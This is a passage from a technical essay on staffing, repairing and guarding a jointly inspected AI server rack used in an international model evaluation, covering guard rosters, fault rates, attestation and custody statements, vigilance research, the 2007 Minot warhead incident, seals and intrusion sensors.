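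Rotation can keep two guards from getting too familiar with each other. Two weeks contain 28 shifts of 12 hours. If each side has five guards and the pairs are fixed, each pair works five or six shifts together. If each side instead draws its guard at random just before each shift, there are 25 possible pairs, and any given pair works together about once on average.

The commanders should probably keep their posts longer than the guards. For the first 16 months at Votkinsk, the same two American colonels alternated in command every three or four weeks. Both spoke Russian and had served at the Moscow embassy. When they were home, they often visited Magna to see how the Americans there were treating the Soviet inspectors. Seeing this firsthand was useful because Soviet officials constantly brought up the subject.

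Guards also need protection from the host's police, who could otherwise arrest A's guard on the way to a shift and leave the weights undefended. INF inspectors had diplomatic immunity from prosecution unless their own government waived it, but the host could demand the removal of an inspector who had broken the inspection rules or committed a crime in the country. At a shared site, the guard's state should be able to bring in a replacement before an expelled guard leaves, so that the host can't use expulsions to empty a post.

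Full diplomatic immunity, however, could help a guard smuggle out a decryption key. The treaty protected inspectors' papers, and a 64-character key fits on a slip of paper. Guards should therefore agree to be searched each time they enter or leave the rack room, and leave their phones and notebooks outside. Their immunity would still apply everywhere else.

### Filling the roster

A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Suppose a guard works 40 hours a week and is away for eight weeks a year on leave, sick or in training. The number of guards needed to fill one post is then

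168 / (40 × 44/52) ≈ 5.0

The next table applies this figure to a permanent site. If the two states wanted neutral witnesses there at all hours, each witness would also need a post.

| Arrangement | People on duty at once | Hours of duty a week | Guards and witnesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard per side | 2 | 336 | 10 |
| One guard per side and a neutral witness | 3 | 504 | 15 |
| Two guards per side | 4 | 672 | 20 |
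| Two guards per side and a neutral witness | 5 | 840 | 25 |

Five guards per post is slightly too few if shifts overlap. A half-hour overlap at each of the three daily shift changes adds 10.5 hours a week and raises the number of guards needed to about 5.3, so with only five, someone would have to work overtime.

For a single two-week run, nobody needs to take leave, so four guards could fill one post by working seven 12-hour shifts each, or 42 hours a week. Five is still a sensible number, because four would have no reserve if one fell ill.

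The same arithmetic may help explain the thin guard at Volkel. Even if all 46 airmen had only stood guard, they could have filled only about nine posts across a storage area, the gates and the alert aircraft. Adding a second sentry to any one post would have taken about five more people.

Posting a second guard from each side at the evaluation rack only while the cabinet is open would take much less guard time than doing so for the whole run, which adds 672 hours of duty. If the cabinet is open for ten hours in total, the extra guards add only 20 hours, which off-duty guards or the specialists on call could cover.

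With this arrangement, each state might send five guards, two hardware specialists, four officers to share the two combinations of its key safe, a commander and a deputy. That makes 13 people, or 18 if the state wanted two guards on duty at all hours. Both figures are well below the 30 people each country could station under the INF Treaty, which would leave room for support staff such as a nurse and a cook.

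## Opening a rack for repair, step by step

The extra guards and the hardware specialists have work to do only while the rack is open. A and B could avoid most of that work, and much of the danger, by agreeing before the test never to open it.

### Leaving failed parts in place

Harack and colleagues discuss two options for dealing with a dead chip in a "pod", their word for a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together, such as a 72-chip rack. The hardware might be able to prove that the chip is off, in which case nobody has to touch it. If the operator prefers to replace the chip, the other state needs an inspector in the room.

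One proposal for military users is a data center in a shipping container, which both states would inspect once and then leave shut. Broken parts would not be repaired unless the container went back to a joint inspection site. The states would build in spare capacity to cover expected failures.

Harack and colleagues do not estimate how much time the inspectors would need, but a rough estimate is possible. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta can expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, or 80 a day. If half of those failures required someone to open a server, and each job took two hours, each state would need 80 inspector-hours a day. That is ten people on eight-hour shifts, which seems affordable for a large data center, and a single rack would need far less.

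Keeping people out may also prevent failures. Microsoft's Project Natick ran a sealed capsule of servers underwater for two years, and fewer than 1 percent of them failed. That was about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The servers probably failed less often because the capsule contained nitrogen and because nobody was there to bump into machines, pull cables or make mistakes during maintenance. A locked cabinet in an ordinary room would provide only the second benefit.

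Nvidia's racks can tolerate some failures. Its GB300 rack has 18 compute trays, which are servers that slide in and out, each with four AI chips and two ordinary processors, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 chips and keeping eight as spares, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. Eight chips fill two trays, so if the test uses 64 chips from the start, two trays can fail without anyone opening the door. The rack can also route traffic around a failed switch.

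### How many faults to expect

Meta's training run for its Llama 3.1 model gives a starting point. The run used 16,384 chips for 54 days and had 419 unplanned interruptions, according to figures that Glenn K. Lockwood reproduces in his notes on reliability. At the same rate, a 72-chip rack running for 14 days would have

419 / (16,384 × 54) × 72 × 14 ≈ 0.5 interruptions.

Using other published rates gives similar results. The IBM figures come from *ReviveMoE* (2026), which also notes that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

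| Where the rate comes from | Published rate | Expected in 72 chips over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 run | 419 interruptions on 16,384 chips in 54 days | 0.5 |
| Meta, later run on about 32,000 chips | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.3, assuming eight chips per server |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | One failure every 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| IBM's AI clusters | Hardware failures of 2–5% a month | 0.2–0.4, if the rate is per server and each tray is a server |

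An average of 0.5 interruptions means about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Not every interruption would need a repair. In Meta's run on 32,000 chips, 78 percent of interruptions were hardware-related, and restarting the server resolved many of the operating-system faults.

Two spare trays would usually be enough. If every fault disables a whole tray and faults are independent, the chance of three or more faults in two weeks is about 1.4 percent when the average for that period is 0.5, and about 5 percent when it is 0.8. *Story of Two GPUs*, a 2025 field study, projected that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to cover chip failures. Nvidia's eight spare chips are 11 percent of the rack's total.

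These estimates rely on older hardware, and a new type of rack may be less reliable. At three times the highest rate, the chance of three or more faults would be 43 percent. Spare trays also can't fix a fault in the backplane, which connects the trays. Semiconductor Engineering mentions reports of signal problems there that could take hours to isolate and fix.

Plug-in memory, where an attacker would fit an interposer, hardly ever fails. Salpekar and colleagues attribute two interruptions, or 0.3 percent, to the servers' system memory. At that rate, about one test in 700 would need a new memory module. The memory built into AI chips stopped the Llama run 72 times, according to *RangeGuard* (2026), which works out to about one test in 12. But replacing that memory means replacing the chip, and in practice probably the whole tray.

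For a two-week test, A and B should therefore keep the rack shut and rely on spare trays. A permanent site would have perhaps 5 to 20 faults a year and would need repairs. The repairs should happen between tests, when A's weights are no longer in the rack.

### Replacing one memory module

Sometimes the spares will run out. Suppose that on day nine a server reports errors in one memory module, and both spare trays are already in use. The servers have plug-in modules, as the Intel and AMD machines in the published attacks did. No published procedure for repairs at a jointly guarded site was found, so the steps here are inferred from the nuclear rules and the known attacks.

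The work starts with a written order. A specialist from each state reads the error log at the console, and they agree on which server, slot and part the job involves. Both commanders then sign the order. This kind of fault is very rare, so the specialists should ask whether someone faked or caused it. They should also ask whether the test could finish without that server, even if it took longer.

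After the usual search, everyone going into the cage enters empty-handed. The tools come from a kit that stays in the rack room, and the specialists count them out and back in.

Before anyone unlocks the cage, the test stops and the rack encrypts and saves B's finished results. Software overwrites the working memory with random data, and both states spot-check it. Overwriting the drives would take too long, so it is better to store only encrypted weights on them and destroy the key. The faulty module may not accept new data, so the guards should cut the power and keep the doors locked for an agreed time while the module's contents fade.

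Nvidia's design would let a technician swap a failed tray while the rest of the rack keeps running. A should not allow this, because its weights would still be in the neighboring trays while the technician worked beside their cables.

Next, the state that didn't supply the spare modules picks one at random. It also picks a few others to take apart before A's weights return. Suppose the supplier has altered *m* of *N* spares, and the other state inspects *j* of them besides the one it installs. The chance that an altered module goes in and the inspection finds nothing is

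(*m*/*N*) × C(*N*−*m*, *j*) / C(*N*−1, *j*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With ten spares and three inspected, the supplier does best by altering two. This gives it a 13 percent chance of success and a 53 percent chance of getting caught. These figures assume that an inspector who takes an altered module apart always recognizes it, which may be too optimistic against a state.

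An officer from each state now brings the keys to the cage and the rack door. Only one technician handles the hardware, while a specialist from each state watches from just out of reach. One of the officers reads the steps aloud.

The watchers also need to know which sockets matter. NVIDIA's guide to its GB200 rack describes a switch at the top that connects the management controllers in all the compute trays. Each of the switches linking the AI chips also has a console socket shaped like an ordinary network socket. Locked covers over these sockets would let the watchers concentrate on the technician's hands.

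A camera with no wireless connection photographs the server before the work, while the slot is empty, and after the work. The picture of the empty slot may be the most useful, because it would show an interposer that someone had fitted earlier. Once the new module is in, both specialists check its height with a gauge.

State A may want to crush the old module immediately in case it still holds data, while State B may want to find out whether someone sabotaged it. They could put it in a box with two locks, examine it together after the test and then destroy it.

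Once the cabinet is locked again and the keys are back in the safes, the server restarts. Each state sends the processor a new random number to include in its attestation, so that nobody can replay an old attestation. The states check the software, the firmware version and the processor's identifier against their records. Both commanders then sign the repair record, and A waits for both signatures before sending its weights again.

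Once the model is running, B can repeat some questions from before the repair and compare the answers. Salpekar and colleagues describe a similar check at Meta, where servers that silently produced wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced these to seven machines, sometimes after several days. Meta now runs the same calculation on different servers, with settings that should make the answers identical, and looks for differences. At the rack, a mismatch could reveal a faulty server or a substituted model, but the check would miss an interposer that only reads the data passing through it, because the answers wouldn't change.

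| Step | Attack it blocks | What a skipped step would look like in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Inventing a fault to get inside | Keys leave the safes with no order, or with only one signature |
| Search and tool count | Bringing in an interposer; carrying out a key | No search entry, or different tool counts before and after |
| Erasure | Reading keys or weights during the work | The cage opens before both states log a spot-check |
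| Choice of spare | Planting an altered module | The installed serial number doesn't match the one drawn on camera |
| One technician, two watchers | Fitting a device to a slot, cable or management port | A watcher leaves the picture, or a step has no matching voice on the recording |
| Photographs and gauge | Leaving an interposer in the server | Missing pictures, or no height measurement |
| Storage of the old part | Removing a part that holds secrets; destroying evidence of sabotage | The old serial number is missing from the box's inventory |
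| Relocking | Returning later without the other state | A key comes back late, or one lock is open on camera |
| Fresh attestation | Running unapproved software or firmware; swapping the processor | No attestation contains the new random numbers |
| Joint signature | Restarting before both states accept the repair | A's weights arrive before the second signature |

### What a fresh attestation can't show

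A valid attestation after the repair is weak evidence that the approved software is running if someone already has the processor's signing key. B might have extracted the key in a warehouse a year ago but had no chance to change the software until the repair. B could then change it and forge an attestation listing the approved software.

Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B has the key. If B has it, B can make sure that A sees a valid attestation. If B doesn't have it and the repair went properly, A also sees a valid attestation. Seeing a valid attestation should therefore leave A's estimate at 5 percent.

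Regular checks during the run have the same weakness. Harack and colleagues suggest sending the hardware a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, so that anyone who disconnected a part to alter it would miss at least one. They note that this works only if nobody has copied the hardware's secret keys. A missed challenge doesn't prove tampering, since AI chips often fail.

Elod, a user on Intel's support forum, raised the same problem in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod pointed out that a thief could take a key from a processor months or years before it is installed, for example if the processor was bought secondhand. Elod asked whether resetting the processor, auditing the machine and locking it up would be enough to restore trust.

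A factory reset of Intel's SGX system gives the machine a new identity, according to the Ritual essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Attestations forged under the old identity then fail, provided the checker accepts only the new one. A and B should therefore jointly reset the processors once the rack is behind both sets of locks, and again after any repair that either state doubts. But a reset can't remove an interposer, and someone who left one there could steal the new key as well.

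### Signed statements of custody

An ordinary attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual essay explains that anyone could run it in a basement. The resulting attestation would look exactly like one from a Google data center.

Intel's remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) explain in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that the statement contains the machine's unique identifier and is signed by either the owner, a cloud company, or a manager of many machines. Software checking an attestation accepts the claim of ownership only if the identifier in the statement matches the one in the attestation.

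The signer doesn't have to be the owner, so even if the host owns the rack, A and B could each sign a statement for every machine in it, and their software could require both statements. Intel has begun to release the tools for this. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on the company's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a program that extracts the identifiers.

Intel's program makes a statement valid for five years by default. The format has no built-in way to cancel a statement early, so Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods. For the rack, each state could issue statements that last 24 hours and renew them only after checking the guards' log. If someone opened the cage, both states would stop renewing their statements until they had rechecked the hardware.

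Sakurai's proposed system, TEE Anchor, applies the same idea to AMD and Arm processors as well as Intel's. Each organization signs certificates for its own machines and publishes a list of the certificates it has canceled. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator, because no production hardware supported the necessary Arm feature. This limitation matters here because Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks use Arm-based Grace processors.

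*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes data center execution assurance, which adds evidence from a second security component called a trusted platform module. The cloud company certifies that module as part of its data center. The processor and the module each produce a report on how the machine started up, and the customer checks that the reports match. An attacker who combined a report from a home computer with one from a real data center should therefore fail. Sakurai objects that the second component adds its own security flaws.

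All these systems depend on the honesty of whoever holds the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the machine was clean when it arrived and that the cloud company won't attack it, for fear of damaging its reputation. A state might accept that damage to get its rival's best model. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, and at a shared site both states can do that.

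The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, comes closer to what rivals need. Its members distrust each other, so witnesses check in person where each processor is, and several organizations jointly manage the registry. New entries need a majority vote. A and B would have to require both states to agree instead, or the state with more allies could register a machine without the other's consent.

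A signed statement is therefore only as reliable as the guards' record behind it. It is still useful because A's weights may be on a server thousands of miles away, where software can withhold them unless officers from both states have signed for the rack that day.

### Fire, leaks and medical emergencies

In an emergency there may be no time for orders, searches or photographs. A and B should agree that rescuers may enter immediately, and that the rack then counts as compromised until both states have rechecked it. Someone might stage an emergency, and under this rule the guards wouldn't have to judge whether it was genuine.

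Harack and colleagues suggest a similar automatic rule for their sealed containers. If a container loses contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, its owner has to bring it in for inspection, without anyone having to accuse the owner of cheating first.

An emergency entry at the rack should trigger a mechanism that destroys the decryption keys and stops the test. Waiting to see whether the rescuers behave suspiciously would be too risky for A. Results produced after the entry wouldn't count.

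Good design can make some entries unnecessary. NVIDIA's liquid-cooled rack has sensors that detect leaks early. If the coolant valves are outside the no-lone zone, one person can stop the flow without going near the servers. Someone would still have to open the cage to dry and inspect the equipment, but could follow the normal repair procedure.

In a fire, firefighters may have to break the door locks, and nobody can reasonably search them or keep a guard beside them in the smoke. Cameras may also be useless. The states should assume that anyone who went in could have reached anything the crew opened.

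A medical emergency is more likely to leave the cage intact. If A's guard collapses in the rack room, B's guard is alone with the cage until help arrives, and the paramedics then bring in unchecked bags. B's guard should call for help and stay with the patient. No rule should make the guard leave the room first or delay the paramedics for a search.

How much the states need to recheck depends on what people could have reached. If the video shows that nobody touched the cage, a joint inspection of its locks, the nearby cables and the room may be enough. If someone opened the cage but guards from both states watched throughout, the specialists should also inspect every server that person could have reached, reset its processors and sign new custody statements.

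If someone had unwatched access to an open rack for more than a minute or two, the states should replace the exposed trays or move the test to another rack. That could be enough time to install a recording device, and a visual inspection might miss one hidden inside a memory module.

B shouldn't have to lose nine days of results because of a kitchen fire. If the rack releases a signed and encrypted batch of results every hour, and both states store a copy away from the building, B would lose at most the last hour's results in an emergency, plus the time needed to recheck or replace the hardware.

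## When guards are distracted or a rack goes unwatched

A loyal guard can still miss an attack by looking away for a few minutes or signing for a check that nobody made. One of the best-documented failures of this kind, at an American air base in 2007, involved no attempted theft or sabotage.

### Six warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its left wing. The crew didn't know about the warheads. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads, and the bomber should have carried 12 unarmed missiles, six on a pylon under each wing.

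According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon because its missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day, so the crews fetched a pylon from the old list that still had its warheads.

An armed cruise missile looks the same from outside as an unarmed one, so the procedure required four groups to check what was inside: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. None of them did it properly. The check in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work until it was over, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during the check. The bomber's navigator inspected the pylon on the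 right wing, which was unarmed, and skipped the one on the left, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's news service.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident, adds that a deputy maintenance chief noticed the wrong pylon number but didn't tell a supervisor. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the Air Force's first investigation, told the senators that about 25 people had failed in some duty. About ten had broken the handling procedures, and the rest had contributed to the scheduling errors.

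For more than 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. At Minot, the loaded bomber had none of the extra guards that a nuclear-armed aircraft should have. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the missiles sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew came to unload them. The crew that came to tow them away followed the procedure and found the warheads.

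The checks had weakened over the years. Minot once marked unarmed pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to compare serial numbers and sign a form whenever bomber weapons changed hands, although it kept this rule for missile warheads. The Defense Science Board found that some crew members didn't think "verify" meant they had to look.

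The United States also mistakenly shipped Minuteman missile parts to Taiwan in 2006. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson assess this error alongside the Minot flight in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators ordered tighter security at American nuclear power plants. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) cites evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that some plants were overworking their guards and lowering hiring standards during this period. Some guards felt so outgunned that they said they would probably run from a terrorist attack.

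The compute trays in an evaluation rack look alike, so a technician could open the tray next to the faulty one while everyone present assumes that someone else has checked the serial number. Each watcher should therefore read the number from the hardware itself and say it aloud before anyone touches a screw. Copying it from the repair order would repeat any mistake already in the order.

### Attention over a long watch

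During the Second World War, British radar operators hunting submarines missed more and more signals as their watches went on, even though they seemed highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of sentry duty research written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes his experiment. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in steps of 0.3 inches per second. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches, and they had to press a key.

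Their detections fell sharply between the first half-hour and the second, then more slowly. Many later studies have found the same pattern. The decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Its size depends on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a study of air traffic controllers, cites one experiment in which detection fell by 15 percent in 30 minutes.

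A guard at the rack would work 12-hour shifts, mostly looking at a locked door. Sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, according to See. The locks matter more than the guards during these hours. A repair is more worrying, because much of the decline in attention occurs within 15 minutes and a two-hour job lasts several times that long.

Telling guards to concentrate probably won't help much. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging Mackworth's subjects to be especially attentive had no effect. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in their vigilance. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

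A repair could include such interruptions. After every few steps, the technician could stand back with empty hands while the watchers rest their eyes. Each state's two hardware specialists could also trade places every 15 minutes. Nobody should touch the server during a changeover, since one specialist is leaving and the other hasn't yet settled in.

Researchers still disagree about what declines as a watcher tires. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may see it just as well but want more certainty before reporting it. Klein and Feltmate add that some watchers stop looking for a while. If guards mainly become reluctant to report, the rule that either guard may stop the work without giving a reason is especially useful. A guard who expects an argument after every false alarm will wait for stronger evidence, and by then the technician may have closed the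 server.

These lapses are worse when the events guards watch for are rare. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) quotes a saying from visual search research that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly enlarged disk in a row of six. They caught a larger share of the enlarged disks when these were more common, but also raised more false alarms.

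Mackworth's subjects knew they were waiting for a double jump, but a guard may have to notice a movement they have never seen before while comparing serial numbers during a repair. Laboratory results for a known target therefore probably overstate how well guards would notice an unexpected one.

### Whether a second checker helps

Cymek tested whether two inspectors are better than one by asking people to search 320 simulated mammograms for a hidden letter E. Only a tenth of the images contained an E, and many contained a similar-looking F. Some people worked alone. Others believed a partner would search the same images before or after them, but couldn't see what the partner had marked.

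People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent. Two inspectors of the same ability working independently would have found about 65 percent between them. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though both numbers were small. Knowing they had a partner didn't make people search less carefully.

In another version, the second inspector could see the first one's marks, which the experimenters had secretly supplied. The marks were all correct until the last 80 images, which contained nine targets but no marks. Second inspectors found only about three of the nine. They had spent less time on each image than first inspectors had (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but they did about as well as people working alone.

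Guards watch at the same time instead of one after the other, and the evidence for that arrangement is less encouraging. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In studies of simulated chemical plants, people checked the automatic system less when they had a partner, and in one study the pair together checked no more than a single person would have. See, however, reports that pairs of operators detect more targets than single operators.

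Hospitals have tried double-checking on a large scale. In a study cited by *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking to 2.12 with two, but the researchers doubted that such a small drop mattered clinically. The nurses may have skipped some checks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that two people checked independently. Likewise, two signatures in a rack's log wouldn't prove that two guards had checked the rack independently.

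The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general argument against adding guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Writing after the 2001 attacks, he warned that efforts to improve nuclear security could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes his three reasons:

- One event can defeat several protections at once. An accident to a DC-10 airliner cut all its backup hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the fuselage.
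- People check less carefully when they know others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down.
- People take more risks when they feel protected, as drivers may when they wear seat belts.

Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat any rule that stops them from getting the job done, for example by propping open a locked door. The Minot crews who hitched up the trailer early may have been doing the same thing.

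Bunn accepted that guards affect one another but thought Sagan's numbers were too pessimistic. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for every guard added. If each guard has effectiveness *e* and any of the *n* guards can stop the attack, the group's effectiveness is

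1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

This formula gives the following results, which match the shapes of the curves that Bunn describes.

| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points each time | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

No public data showed which model was right, and Bunn was writing about guards who fight off attackers, not people watching a server. But a second guard helps in all three columns, while the value of a fourth or fifth depends on the assumptions. Bunn also notes that a larger force makes two-person rules possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule.

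Suppose one of A's guards misses 10 percent of wrong acts when watching alone. If adding a second guard makes each careless enough to miss 20 percent, and their lapses are independent, about 4 percent of wrong acts get past both. That is worse than the 1 percent that would get past two guards who were each as careful as the first was alone, but better than the 10 percent that gets past one guard. The second guard would become useless only if each started missing about 32 percent, because 0.32² is roughly 0.1.

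An opposed pair has one advantage here, because A's guard can't count on B's guard to protect A's weights. Two guards from the same state are more likely to rely on each other. Their commander could assign one to watch the technician's hands and the other to watch the open server and its cables, so each knows that nobody else is doing that job. They should also write down what they saw before comparing notes, to keep their checks independent.

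### Three minutes at an open server

The shortest published time for the TEE.fail attack is three minutes, and a rehearsed attacker might fit the interposer faster. If the cabinet is open for ten hours in total and a guard watches it well for 99 percent of that time, the gaps add up to six minutes. An attacker would need one long gap or a task they could split across several short ones.

The technician's body is probably the most common cause of a gap in observation. Someone leaning into a server hides the memory slots from anyone standing behind, and the watchers have to stay out of arm's reach. Sliding the tray out completely and putting it on a table in the middle of the cage would help. The two specialists could then stand on opposite sides, with a camera overhead. If the job has to happen inside the cabinet, the technician should work from one side of the opening.

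Any watcher who can't see both of the technician's hands should say "stop" at once. The American nuclear rules allow a brief loss of sight, which would be too loose here because a moment might be enough to press a prepared device into place. Under the stricter rule, the technician may have to stop 20 times in an hour. Both states should allow for that in the repair schedule, or the watchers will start ignoring brief losses of sight.

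Other people can block the view too. With a technician, two specialists, an officer reading the steps and perhaps extra guards, six or seven people may stand around one cabinet. Marks on the floor would show each person where to stand. They could rehearse on the mock rack before the real job and move the marks until everyone can see.

Shift changes are less dangerous while the cabinet is locked, because nobody can reach a server without opening several locks. A two-week run with 12-hour shifts has 27 shift changes, and each distracts four guards for a few minutes while they exchange keys and news. However, an incoming guard may accept a mistaken belief from an outgoing one, much as the Minot crews did. If the outgoing guard says that both locks on the cage are fastened, the incoming pair should still pull on them.

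Guards should not change shifts in the middle of a repair. If a job overruns, the technician can stop work and the guards can lock the cabinet before anyone leaves. The half-hour overlap between shifts gives them time to do this without leaving the watch room empty.

An attacker could stage an alarm to distract people for longer. If a door alarm sounds in the corridor while a server is open, everyone will want to look toward the noise, and even a false alarm might occupy them for five minutes. The technician should first step back from the server. The guards in the watch room deal with the corridor while the specialists keep watching the open tray. If everyone has to leave, the emergency rule applies.

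### Cameras

Someone watching several camera feeds from another room is doing much the same job as Mackworth's subjects, and gets tired. Cameras are therefore more useful as a record to study after a specific event than as a substitute for the guards.

That recording may be enough for B, which can discard suspect results. A needs to check it before sending its weights back after a repair, so A's commander could refuse to sign the repair record until fresh reviewers have watched the whole recording. For a two-hour repair filmed by three cameras, this would take one person six hours, or three people two hours if each took one camera. The reviewers could pause, enlarge the picture and take breaks, which a guard can't do during the repair.

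Cameras would still miss a great deal. A camera behind the technician has the same blocked view as a guard standing there. It can't show what is inside a memory module or whether a radio receiver is active, and from a poor angle it may not distinguish two similar sockets. Someone could also feed old footage to the recorder. A clock in view that shows a new random number from each state every few seconds would make this harder.

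The pictures may also contain secrets. A camera above the console could capture B's test questions on the screen, an officer typing a password, or the shape of a cabinet key. Its pictures could also help the rival's intelligence service identify the people on the roster. Covering the status lights would not prevent any of this.

Some of the remedies conflict. A hood over the keyboard hides the password but also a hand reaching for a socket at the back of the console. It would be better to keep the hood small, put the sockets behind a locked cover and aim a camera at the cover. Officers could log in with a physical token as well as a password, so that a recording of the password would not be enough to gain access. Each state could also inspect the other's planned camera angles before the test and object to any that show a screen.

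### Seals

A tamper-evident seal is meant to show an inspector that someone has opened whatever it was fastened to, but it doesn't keep anyone out. It works only if the inspector can detect the tampering, and Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years finding out how often inspectors could do so.

In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia describe tests of 94 seal designs, most of them in widespread use. The team defeated all 94, getting into whatever each seal protected without leaving signs that the normal inspection would detect. The 132 attacks took from three seconds to 125 minutes and averaged 4.3 minutes.

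*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) extended the work to 244 designs, including some for nuclear use, and the team defeated all of those too. The fastest attack on each seal took one practiced person, working alone with simple tools, a median of 43 seconds and an average of 1.4 minutes. The earlier study's average covered every attack, not just the fastest, so the lower average here doesn't show that seals had become worse.

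| Quickest attack on each of 244 seals | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to invent it | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. On average, each extra dollar spent on a seal added 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat it.

These figures are less certain than they look. Of the 393 attacks Johnston counted as successful, the team had proven only 7 percent in rigorous blind tests with the seals' users or inspectors. Less formal tests supported another 7 percent. For 52 percent, the users saw a demonstration or heard a briefing and agreed that the attack would work. The team relied on its own judgment for the remaining 34 percent. Some of those attacks might fail against a suspicious inspector, but an attacker needs only one working method to defeat a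 seal.

A state would have more money and time than Johnston's team needed, so A and B should each assume that the other can defeat any seal it has been able to buy and study. A seal on the cover of a management port might delay an unwatched attacker by less than a minute.

Seals are still useful alongside other checks. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement, its researchers pointed out that a defeated seal doesn't mean the whole security program has failed. The Air Force uses numbered wire seals this way at its missile launch centers, where an intruder would also have to beat two combination locks and match a number that the maintenance team checks with someone off site.

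Training inspectors may help more than buying better seals. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 percent of the attacks, and these more often involved changing how people installed and inspected a seal than changing the seal itself. Inspectors need to practice on attacked sample seals. Each state could put its own seal on the rack beside the other's, train its own inspectors and keep its samples secret.

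Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which store information showing that nobody has tampered yet and erase it as soon as someone does, leaving the attacker nothing to hide. An ordinary seal has to keep a sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide the sign or replace the seal. Inspecting an anti-evidence seal also requires reading the stored information, so a guard can't just claim to have looked. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes, but he reported no independent attempts to defeat them.

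### Intrusion sensors

A switch on each door, a light sensor inside the cabinet and an accelerometer on the frame could all detect someone opening a panel. They react within seconds, whereas an inspector might not see a broken seal until the next morning. But they are much less useful during an authorized repair, when the doors are open and the frame is moving anyway.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the sensors produce one a day, and A thinks there is a 5 percent chance of one break-in at the cabinet during the two weeks. A would then expect 14 false alarms and 0.05 real ones, or 280 false alarms for every real one. After a few nights, most guards would expect the next alarm to be false.

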